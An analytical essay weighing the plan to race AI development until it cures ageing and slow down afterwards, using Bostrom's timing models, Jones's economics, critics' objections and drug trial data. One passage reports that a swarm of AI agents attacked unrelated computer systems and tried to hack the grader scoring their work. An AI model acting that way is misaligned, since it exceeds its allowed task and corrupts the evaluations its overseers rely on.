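# Racing to AI-driven life extension first and slowing AI down afterwards: can the plan work?

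## What the plan proposes and where it comes from

The plan is to develop artificial intelligence quickly until long lives are secure, and then to slow down. Its supporters hope that powerful AI could find treatments that stop or reverse ageing soon enough to save people alive today, and they would accept a high risk of disaster now for that chance. They would become cautious afterwards because someone who expects to live for centuries has much more to lose than someone who expects a few more decades.

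In the plan's race phase, companies and governments develop AI fast and accept a high risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome in which AI kills everyone or nearly everyone. In the slow phase that follows, they slow down and accept very little of that risk. The switch point is the event or date that ends the race phase. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is future AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

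The other danger is already here. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. He estimates that the average living person has about 40 years left, by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from worldwide life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) and rounding. The method is crude, since people who have already reached 30 will on average live past 73, but a few years either way matter little compared with the gain he hopes for. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

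Background mortality is the yearly chance of dying from anything other than an AI catastrophe, and it determines how many people die during a delay. The 62 million deaths a year come to about 0.75% of the people now alive. Bostrom's models use a constant 2.5%, or 1 in 40, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. Real death rates are low for the young and climb steeply with age, so a constant rate overstates deaths in the first years of a delay. For a delay of a year or two, his models produce roughly three times as many deaths as his own daily figure implies.

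A cure for ageing would not prevent all of these deaths either. *Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026) attributes 70% of deaths worldwide to age-related disease. David Wood runs the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which tests anti-ageing treatments on mice. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year.

### Whose interests count

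The case for racing relies heavily on the person-affecting view in ethics, according to which only effects on people who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, matter. On an impersonal view, the good of all possible future people counts, including people who may never be born. A 2020 summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* quotes him expressing this view as "the more happy lives created, the better".

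The philosopher Derek Parfit begins *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* with a case that closely fits this plan. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when they die human history ends. On a strict person-affecting view, it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed, since everybody who ever exists got the life they chose. On an impersonal view, the loss could be enormous, unless, as Parfit's pessimists believe, most lives contain too much suffering for it to be right to create more.

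In practice, a person-affecting view protects very few people who are not yet conceived, even in the next few generations. A policy big enough to change the pace of technology also changes which couples conceive and when, so different children are born, and no particular child is better or worse off. Bostrom made this point in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It means that "people who exist or will exist anyway" includes few people beyond "people alive now".

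The view considers all eight billion people alive, so it isn't selfish. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor gain most from an early launch of superintelligence, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting.

Living people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, an objection the mathematician Olle Häggström raises to Bostrom's 2026 paper in *Full speed ahead!*. Suppose ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Häggström expects most of them to find the question crazy and not to accept even 1%. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though it doesn't seem far-fetched. If he is right, the race phase lacks the support of the people it is supposed to save.

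### From astronomical waste to risky surgery

The argument dates back more than twenty years, to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Stars are giving off energy that nobody uses, and even on his most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies prevents more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. For a utilitarian who counts all possible people, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

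Bostrom then asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy that distant future, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each existing person, a terrible loss but one on the same broad scale as world poverty or disease. However, Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough that would let some living people reach that future at less than about 1%. Given that chance, the survival of the species is not enough, because the people now alive have to survive too, and this is already the whole motive for the plan's race phase. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore stress fast technological progress, and weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.

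Bostrom returned to the two views in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 27: Pathways and enablers* (2015), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace agreed with him that the person-affecting view probably favours speeding up many technologies as things stand.

By 2026 Bostrom had devoted a paper to this side issue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom answered that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead describes a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would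 bring many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon, who represents research on AI safety, may become available.

The comparison with a patient shows that waiting can do harm, but it fits less well in other respects. A patient decides for one person, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, and Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. A patient's death also leaves the rest of humanity alive. Bostrom deliberately sets this last difference aside. He reserves the impersonal view for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

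### Plans that are easy to mistake for this one

The plan would slow AI down after the cures for ageing arrive, whereas Bostrom's paper defends a pause before them. He summarises his proposal as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly, then pause before deploying it fully. In many of his scenarios the pause lasts some months or a few years, during which researchers test and repair the actual system. Superintelligence is put to work on ageing only after the pause ends.

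Whether it makes sense to race first and slow down afterwards depends on the form the risk takes. A one-off risk occurs once, at the step to a new kind of AI, like the risk of dying on the operating table. A continuing risk comes back every year that people develop or use AI. Suppose that nearly all the danger lies in launching superintelligence, and that only superintelligence can cure ageing. Then by the time the cures exist, the danger has passed or everyone is dead, and slowing down would prevent little harm. The plan makes sense only if weaker AI can deliver the cures first, or if a large share of the risk continues after they arrive. Bostrom declines to draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence because nothing in his argument depends on it, but the distinction may matter a great deal for this plan.

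The economist Charles Jones studied another arrangement in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises in a footnote. A planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth, and all of the risk comes from a constant yearly chance of human extinction while it runs. The best running time depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate much more risk in total. Jones's model therefore treats longer lives as a reward for running AI, while someone who wants to race and then slow down also treats them as a reason to stop.

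### Who defends which half

Bostrom gives the fullest case for speed, on person-affecting assumptions. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, an online post, makes a rougher calculation, comparing the deaths that a ten-year pause in AGI would cause with those it would prevent, on the assumption that AI kills either everyone at once or nobody. ("E/acc" is short for "effective accelerationist", someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible.) The post's author concedes that the answer might depend on how much one values humanity's long-term future.

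Other people seem to hold the view less openly. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe people who admit in private that they would risk every life on the planet for a small chance of immortality for themselves and their loved ones. They call this "mustache-twirling villainy" and recommend brain preservation instead. Wood has often heard a milder argument that AI might kill us, but ageing certainly will without major progress in AI. Both accounts come from opponents of the race. They are decent evidence that the attitude exists, but not of how common it is.

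Wood himself defends the slow half. His hypothesis is that hopelessness about ageing makes people more willing to gamble on AI, and that credible progress against ageing would make them less willing. He wants that progress to come from laboratory experiments and the AI that already exists, so in his version no race comes first. (His foundation is raising money for the experiments, which is worth knowing when he says how much they could change.)

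Bostrom also supports slowing AI down if effective anti-ageing treatments arrive before superintelligence, or if people can clearly see them coming. In that case, the best date for launching superintelligence could be decades later. He thinks this more plausible if AGI is several decades away. *Artificial intelligence in life extension* is more hopeful about AI built for particular tasks, which it says could help people alive today reach longevity escape velocity and survive until more advanced AI appears. This fits the plan's order, with cures from weaker AI coming first, but the paper treats longer life as a way to reach stronger AI, which gives no reason to delay it.

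Nobody appears to have defended both halves in print as a single plan. Grace comes closest. She agrees that concern for existing people favours speed for now, but adds that people with this view should become afraid of catastrophe again as soon as society has "some modest chance" of greatly extending life. That point would come much earlier than a finished cure, which is a problem for anyone who wants to race. People who race because they expect AI to cure ageing within their lifetimes already believe that they have a reasonable chance of a very long life. By Grace's reasoning, they should be careful now, unless that chance depends on developing AI quickly.

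The first question in judging the plan is how much risk is worth accepting before long lives are secure. Can the cures come before the main danger, or does the same AI bring both? If the cures come first, how much should development slow down, and when should the slowdown start? What would count as having secured longevity? People who promise caution later may not want it when the time comes, so what would hold them to the promise, and what would get their rivals to slow down at the same time? Could another route, such as pausing before deployment or paying for research on ageing directly, offer the same long lives with less risk?

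## Setting how much risk to accept before longevity

Anyone carrying out the plan has to first decide the highest probability of an AI catastrophe at which going ahead still makes sense. This threshold is 97% in the simplest version of Bostrom's argument, but it can easily fall below 20% once waiting becomes an option.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, the average living person has 40 years left. With it, if nothing goes wrong, the average is 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

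(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any x below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people would have had anyway. The threshold is so high because the prize is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved harder to treat than people hoped, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom also considers the possibility that life after the launch would be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the two thresholds would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

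This model compares launching with never launching and leaves out the option of waiting. A patient might reasonably accept an operation that kills 97 patients in 100 if the only alternative were no operation ever, but hardly anyone would accept it if the surgeon were likely to be better next year. Suppose safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who faces a 97% risk and waits a year has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in the meantime, and then faces a risk of about 87%. Waiting that year raises their life expectancy from 42 years to about 174. So even a person who cares only about the length of their own life shouldn't accept a 97% risk, unless safety research no longer lowers it.

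### When waiting is possible

Bostrom's second model asks when to launch. Let m₀ be background mortality before the launch, m₁ the yearly chance of dying after a successful one, and p the probability that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety research lowers p at a rate r. (This is a continuous rate, like continuously compounded interest, so yearly progress of 10% means r = 0.105.)

Waiting a little longer brings two gains. People go on living in the meantime, which adds one year of life per year of delay. The risk also falls by r × p a year, and each percentage point is worth a hundredth of 1,400 years, or 14 years. The cost is that a share m₀ of people die each year before the launch, and each of them loses what the launch would have been worth, which is (1 − p) × 1,400 years. Since 1,400 is 1/m₁, the gains and the cost balance when

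1 + r × p/m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Waiting is better while the risk is above this threshold, and people should launch once the risk falls to it. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. With yearly safety progress of 10%, the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%.

If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far. About 21% of the people now alive die of other causes during the wait, and the rest then face nearly a one-in-five chance of dying at the launch. Compared with an immediate launch, waiting still raises the average person's expected life from 700 years to about 910. The rule depends only on the current risk and the three rates, so someone who repeats the calculation every year will arrive at the same launch date.

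With r at zero, the formula gives 97% again. The launch-or-never model is therefore the special case in which nobody ever makes AI any safer. The same formula gives these results for other rates of progress:

| Yearly safety progress | Acceptable-risk threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
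| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People who are optimistic about safety research should accept the least risk, because they can expect a much safer launch after a short wait, while pessimists should accept more because waiting gains them little. To defend launching at a risk of 50%, someone has to believe that another year of research would lower the risk by less than about 2.3% of its current level. Bostrom considers a range of rates of safety progress without estimating which is right, so readers need their own estimate of that rate, the most important input, before they can use his model to decide how much risk to accept.

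The 1,400 years matter much less here than in the launch-or-never model. A commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, called the figure arbitrary and wrote that using a million or a billion years instead would make the model favour immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That prediction is wrong once waiting is possible. With 10% safety progress, a lifespan of a million years raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2% and shortens the nine-year wait by about three months. A much smaller gain has a larger effect. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be about 6%, and a risk that started at 50% would call for a wait of more than 19 years.

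Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year roughly triples the risk that seems worth accepting, though it is a reasonable simplification for a first model. With the real figure of about 0.75%, the threshold at 10% safety progress drops from 19% to about 6%. The threshold would rise slowly as today's population aged, but a risk that started at 50% would still call for a wait of 15 to 20 years.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

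Many people care less about years that lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as this year. An expectation of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and an expectation of 40 years is worth about 18. The launch-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 44% as a result, so a modest amount of impatience removes more than half of it. When waiting is possible, the discount rate ρ joins the bottom of the fraction:

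p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

With 10% safety progress, this gives a threshold of about 15% and a wait of 11.3 years from a starting risk of 50%.

Better lives push the other way. If a year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, and the discount rate stays at 3%, the threshold rises to about 25% and the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. The general formula is

p = (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r) × (1 − A/C)

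where A is the discounted value of life if nobody ever launches and C is the discounted value of life after a successful launch. As life after the launch gets better, A/C shrinks towards zero, but the threshold can never rise above the first fraction, which is 34% here. Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk of 50%, because people who wait have a better chance of reaching it.

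A study that Bostrom cites bears on the assumption that quality of life would double. Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. Bostrom uses this result against the idea that life beyond about 70 adds little, and it supports him there. But it also means that most of these patients valued a year in their current condition at least eleven-twelfths as much as a year in excellent health, far more than the half that a doubling would imply. Better health alone would probably not double the value of a year for them, so the rest would have to come from wealth and whatever else superintelligence might bring.

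Bostrom's last adjustment is for caution. Most people would not consider 1,400 years of life 35 times as valuable as 40, so he makes the value of a life grow more slowly than its length. The value is proportional to the life's discounted, quality-adjusted years raised to the power 0.74, an exponent he takes from health economics studies, whose estimates mostly lie between 0.65 and 0.85. Added to the adjustments for discounting and better lives, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, with a risk of about 21% at launch.

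This exponent implies only mild caution. Ignoring discounting, someone with this exponent would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept the same gamble if the chance of dying were just under 40%. Bostrom thinks few people would take the coin flip, even with $10,000 or an extra year of life added, and few of those who refused would probably change their minds at 40%. The exponent may describe choices about a few more years of ordinary life quite well but understate people's reluctance to risk the life they have for a chance of living for centuries.

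With 10% safety progress, the threshold is between 15% and 25% in these four versions of the model. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 5% and a life ten times as good in his appendices, which widens the range to roughly 13% to 32%.

### Longer lives against higher incomes

Jones's study of AI and economic growth includes a one-off risk as well as the continuing risk described earlier. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who must decide whether to adopt a powerful AI that either kills everyone immediately or delivers its benefits for good. Without the AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. With it, incomes grow by 10% a year. The planner adds up everyone's wellbeing, discounts the future at an effective 1% a year before mortality, and values a year of life at six times what an average person consumes in a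 year. (For the United States, this is about $250,000.)

The result depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If AI brings only faster growth, the planner should accept a risk of at most 4.9% when risk aversion is 2, and at most 1.9% when it is 3. If AI also halves yearly mortality to 0.5%, so that people live 200 years on average, these limits rise to 29.0% and 26.5%.

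In this model, longer lives count for much more than extra income because the wellbeing a person can get from one year has a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 2, a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6 units of wellbeing and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore improve each year by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would have brought part of that anyway, so the cutoff is only 7.1% even for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich overnight. The total value of extra years of life has no such ceiling, since each one adds its full value. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change a person's chance of being alive.

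If incomes are ignored, a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years, because the planner discounts each future year by 1% for time and another 1% for the chance of having died. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25% risk of losing the 67 years leaves an expected 50, so longer life alone gives a cutoff of 25%. The enormous growth in incomes adds only another 1.5 to 4 percentage points.

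Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth once AI has taken over the economy's key decisions. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner would sacrifice a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might forgo the technology altogether if the risk could not be brought to zero. They find that this changes only if there is no upper limit on wellbeing per year. Since their question is about growth, the result fits Jones's cutoffs of 2% to 5% and does not contradict his higher ones. For the plan, this means that longer lives would have to justify a risky race phase, because faster growth alone would justify very little risk.

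Jones's cutoffs also apply only to a choice between launching and never launching. He notes that delay may be better while safety work can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply when it can't. Quoting his 29% as the acceptable risk for a race today is the same mistake as quoting Bostrom's 97% that way.

### Whose deaths for whose years

For an individual, a 20% chance that everyone dies is as dangerous as a lottery that kills 20% of people. Both the economic and philosophical versions of the argument rely on this equivalence. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that accounting for this could lower his cutoffs for acceptable risk. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe could more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies.

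A commenter under Bostrom's post argued from this footnote that, on the launch-or-never model, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be as good a deal as a 97% risk of killing everyone. The objection also holds at less extreme figures. At a threshold of 19%, the equivalent deal would kill about 1.5 billion of the eight billion people alive, which would still be monstrous. But humanity would survive that deal, so anyone who cares at all about what happens to humanity should find the shared gamble worse.

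Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy would go up, not whether a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers were the same. This distinction has some merit, because everyone who bears the risk in a shared gamble also stands to gain, whereas the victims of a sacrifice get nothing.

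But that defence depends on the gains being shared, and another commenter asked why anyone should assume they would be. If only one person in ten received the treatments and the others got nothing from AI, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the launch-or-never threshold based on that average would still be 77%. For the other nine people in ten, the right threshold would be zero, because they could only lose from a launch.

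The defence is also stronger if people have agreed to take part. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent at all. His own demand for majority consent stops short of unanimity, which he accepts would amount to a ban. He also anticipates the answer that people are confused about what they want, and that a rapid launch would serve their true interests. He calls this paternalism, and although he does not reject every kind of paternalism, he rejects one that offers long life at a 95% risk of killing everybody. (The 95% comes from the corner of Bostrom's results where safety research achieves nothing, so it is hardly a typical case. The point about consent applies just as well at 19%.)

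People who die during a delay have not agreed to it either. Their lack of consent matters more if stopping someone from developing a cure harms patients than if it only fails to help them. Most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which favours waiting. But a ban is harder to classify, because it actively stops someone who would otherwise have helped.

### Outcomes and wishes that life-years leave out

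Bostrom's models treat a failed launch as death and give it a value of zero. Several commenters thought much worse outcomes were possible. One argued that powerful people who aligned AI to themselves might dominate everyone else forever, and that near misses in making AI safe would typically end in something like this. If a failed launch were on average as bad as a successful one is good, the threshold would halve, from 19% to about 9%. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. The acceptable probability of building a misaligned one could then be higher than the acceptable probability of extinction, as long as the survivors' lives were worth living.

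Jan Kulveit, another critic in the LessWrong discussion, objected that counting years of life ignores much of what living people want, including for their children to survive and for humanity to carry on. Bostrom replied that people do have such wishes, and that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for parents favours an earlier one. In the paper, he suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. He left the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis on impersonal grounds.

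That seems to overlook existing people's wish that humanity should survive, which belongs in any full account of their interests, even on a person-affecting view. Love for one's parents favours an earlier launch, but this wish has no obvious counterpart that does.

People disagree about how strong the wish is. One commenter argued that people's behaviour shows little sign of it: birth rates are falling, people save little for the distant future, and concern about the climate has repeatedly lost out to cheap fuel. Bostrom thinks that governments act more like servants of their current citizens than like neutral guardians of everyone who might ever live. His opponent accepted this, but answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everybody now alive is happy. This answer is persuasive, because falling birth rates show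 that many people don't want more children themselves, which is little evidence of whether they would mind if no children were ever born again.

Elderly patients in the study were asked to give up time in exchange for health, so their answers can't settle how much risk of extinction people would accept for a longer life. Testing Häggström's guess that most would refuse even a 1% risk would require a survey on that question. Ideally, it would cover both a fifth of humanity dying and a one-in-five chance that everybody dies, since the two answers should match under the models' assumptions.

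Bostrom told his critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he holds all things considered. He treats it as one of several ethical views that each get some weight in what he calls a moral parliament, and he thinks it is worth working out what each would recommend. Häggström regards this as a way of escaping responsibility, because Bostrom chose to publish the case for speed first and leave the opposing analysis for a future that might not arrive. Whether or not that complaint is fair, a risk threshold based only on the person-affecting view can't be the final answer for someone who also gives weight to other views.

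### Counting people who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, individual deaths during a delay matter little compared with humanity's survival. The relevant risk of waiting is that something other than AI, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, ends humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this risk against the risk from AI. In the threshold formula, the yearly chance of such an extinction replaces background mortality, and m₁ drops out if success would remove the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 1 in 1,000. With 10% safety progress, the threshold is then just under 1%, and a starting risk of 50% calls for a wait of about 38 years. The threshold is about 1% instead of 19% entirely because of whose deaths are counted.

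Some people think an AI that replaced humanity might have valuable lives of its own, so they would consider less of the future lost. They could accept a higher risk on impersonal grounds, although the people alive at the time would still die.

One of Jones's results seems to contradict all this. When his planner discounts the future very little, the cutoff for an AI that brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives falls to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If the AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises above 90%. He explains this with a simpler case, a world where the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles the number of people alive at any moment, forever. A utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that, because a 50% chance of twice as much life gives the same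 expected amount of life.

The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that humanity must get longer lives now or never. If people could have the same treatments 50 years later at a much lower risk, nearly all of those future generations would still enjoy them, so the utilitarian would wait rather than gamble.

Most people probably hold a mixture of the two views, and even a little concern for future generations considerably lowers the risk they should accept. A commenter on LessWrong proposed testing this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's example with a starting risk of 50% and 10% yearly safety progress, this sacrifice would allow them to wait a little under 20 years, instead of the 9.4 that the person-affecting model recommends. The risk of extinction at the launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, and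 their life expectancy would fall from about 910 years to about 820. At the high death rate Bostrom uses, 39% of the people now alive would die before the launch, instead of 21%.

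## Checking whether the cures can come before the main danger

In Bostrom's models, the danger and the cures come on the same day, because a launch either kills everyone or ends ageing. Racing first and slowing down afterwards can work only if the cures arrive before most of the danger.

### Three possible orders of events

The plan works best if AI finds the cures while it is still too weak to be very dangerous. A system trained on chemistry and protein data might design drugs that repair most of the damage of ageing without being able to write software or deceive anybody. People would then have a reason to race only until they had built that system, because anything stronger would add risk and very little extra life. Nearly all of the danger would still be preventable when the slowdown began.

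Ageing may be too hard for anything short of superintelligence to cure. If so, the plan requires taking the most dangerous step, building superintelligence, before slowing down, and the slowdown would then come too late to prevent much of the danger.

The plan works worst if dangerous AI arrives first and the cures come years later. A very capable AI might design a good treatment in its first month, but doctors would still have to give it to people and wait to see what happened. If the slowdown starts only once cures are proven, the race continues through those years, well past the point at which AI became dangerous. Most of that extra risk brings no benefit, because the trials have to wait for patients to age, and faster AI progress does not shorten that wait.

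Bostrom mentions that the cures could still come before the main danger if developers built AGI but did not deploy it fully, and used it only for specialised work such as medicine. This helps if most of the danger comes from deployment. But a recent incident suggests that a company runs some risk even if it keeps its strongest model in the laboratory. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

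### One-off risk and continuing risk

If superintelligence has to come before the cures, slowing down afterwards is useful only if some of the risk remains. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats superintelligence as a one-off risk, because once it exists, either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence (one with the goals its makers intended) can prevent all later catastrophes.

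That conclusion is almost true by definition for an aligned superintelligence, but real systems may be harder to classify. A system might behave well for years and then fail. Its makers might also replace it every few months with a stronger version that nobody has tested for long. Bostrom notes that there may be a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, though he expects his main points to still apply. Twenty steps with a 1% risk each carry a combined risk of about 18%, and someone living through them could hardly tell them from a continuing risk.

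Even a small remaining risk matters to people who expect to live for centuries. Suppose humanity survives the launch and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If further AI development then adds a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, life expectancy falls to about 370 years. So a slow phase could be well worth having even if only superintelligence can deliver the cures, provided the remaining risk comes from building more AI. If the risk comes from the superintelligence already running, slowing new development would not reduce it.

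Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about repeated risk in an online discussion. Habryka thinks future people matter enormously, but he was describing the view of people who count only the eight billion alive today. He wrote that they want to slow AI down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. (The figure presumably comes from the death rate, since slightly under 1% of the world's population dies each year.) Anyone who followed this rule consistently would accept a 1% risk every year for faster progress, and humanity would more likely than not die out within a century. The arithmetic is right, since the chance of surviving 100 such years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

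Greenblatt answered that someone who wants as many living people as possible to reach the age of 1,000 would not keep taking gambles that would probably kill them all, unless there were no safer way. He also doubted that the choice would keep coming up, because he sees AI as the one big case in which people can accept a risk to humanity's future in exchange for much longer lives.

His point about people who want to reach 1,000 seems right. While people are still ageing, roughly 1% of them die during each year of delay. After a cure, fewer than 0.1% would die each year, so anyone who recalculated would accept far less risk to go faster. Habryka's century of gambles would happen only if people kept using the 1% figure long after it stopped being true.

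The claim that AI is a single trade is harder for supporters of the plan to use. If it is true, the danger is over once the cures arrive, and slowing down afterwards would achieve little. If it is false, Habryka's calculation applies for as long as the race lasts. Even a single trade can be a terrible one. If launching today had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and each year of delay lowered that chance by only 0.9 percentage points, the one-point rule would still favour launching immediately.

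Greenblatt thought the disagreement mattered less in practice than it seems. Even under the one-point rule, he would probably favour delaying the most powerful AI for about ten years. He gave only about a 7% chance that the world would spend or delay anywhere near as much as the rule recommends.

### What a longer race costs

Suppose that racing carries a risk of 2% a year, that AI needs ten years to discover treatments for ageing, and that trials take another ten. The cumulative risk is 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 33% over twenty. A society that stops racing when the treatments enter trials therefore runs an 18% risk, while one that keeps racing until doctors can prescribe them runs a 33% risk and gets them at almost the same time.

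Racing can also expose people to too much risk before the treatments are discovered. Suppose racing takes ten years with a 2% yearly risk of death from AI, while a slower path takes 15 years with a 0.5% yearly risk. If 0.75% of people die of other causes each year, someone alive today has about a 76% chance of reaching the cures by racing and an 83% chance on the slower path. At the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's models, both chances are about 63%. Nobody knows the real yearly risk from AI, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. The answer depends heavily on how many years racing would save, and the evidence from medicine on that is discouraging.

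### How long the cures would take

Drugs approved in the 2010s typically took about 10.5 years to get from their first tests in people to approval, according to Nuijten and van Gelder (2026), in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Phase I, which checks safety and dose, took 2.3 years. Phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years, and the larger comparisons in phase III took 3.3. Regulators then needed another 1.3 years. There is no clear sign yet that AI has shortened this process. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade publication, reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

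The best test case is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that mostly affects older people. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the protein that the drug blocks and the drug itself. The company identified the protein at the end of 2019. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) puts the time from there to a compound ready for further testing at 18 months, compared with three to four years by older methods. Development since then has moved at the usual pace. In an early trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. A year-long phase III trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026.

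Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the company hopes for approval in September 2030 at the earliest. On that schedule, AI will have saved about two years in a process that still takes nearly eleven. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once AI has produced a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". He is aiming at ageing itself and calls the lung disease a "gateway indication". He thinks the same protein may be involved in more than 60 conditions, but accepts that Insilico still has to prove the protein matters for ageing.

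No AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that American regulators should decide on in early 2027. Even that is a doubtful example, because the head of research at Nimbus, which discovered it, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". A treatment for psoriasis or scarred lungs is also far from a cure for ageing.

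AI may help more by reducing failures. Nuijten and van Gelder give success rates of 47%, 28% and 55% for the three trial phases and 92% for the final review, so 6.7% of drugs that enter trials reach patients. Small companies that use AI are doing better in the early phases. IQVIA (2026), a drug development data firm, found that 75% of these companies' AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase I. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a phase II success rate of 45% for companies built around AI.

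If both rates held up and the later stages didn't change, the overall chance of success would rise to about 17%. Researchers who tested ten unrelated candidates at once would then have an 85% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% today. AI could therefore bring forward the first working treatment without shortening any trial, because researchers would have to start again less often. But the evidence is still thin, and ten drugs based on the same mistaken idea about ageing would probably all fail.

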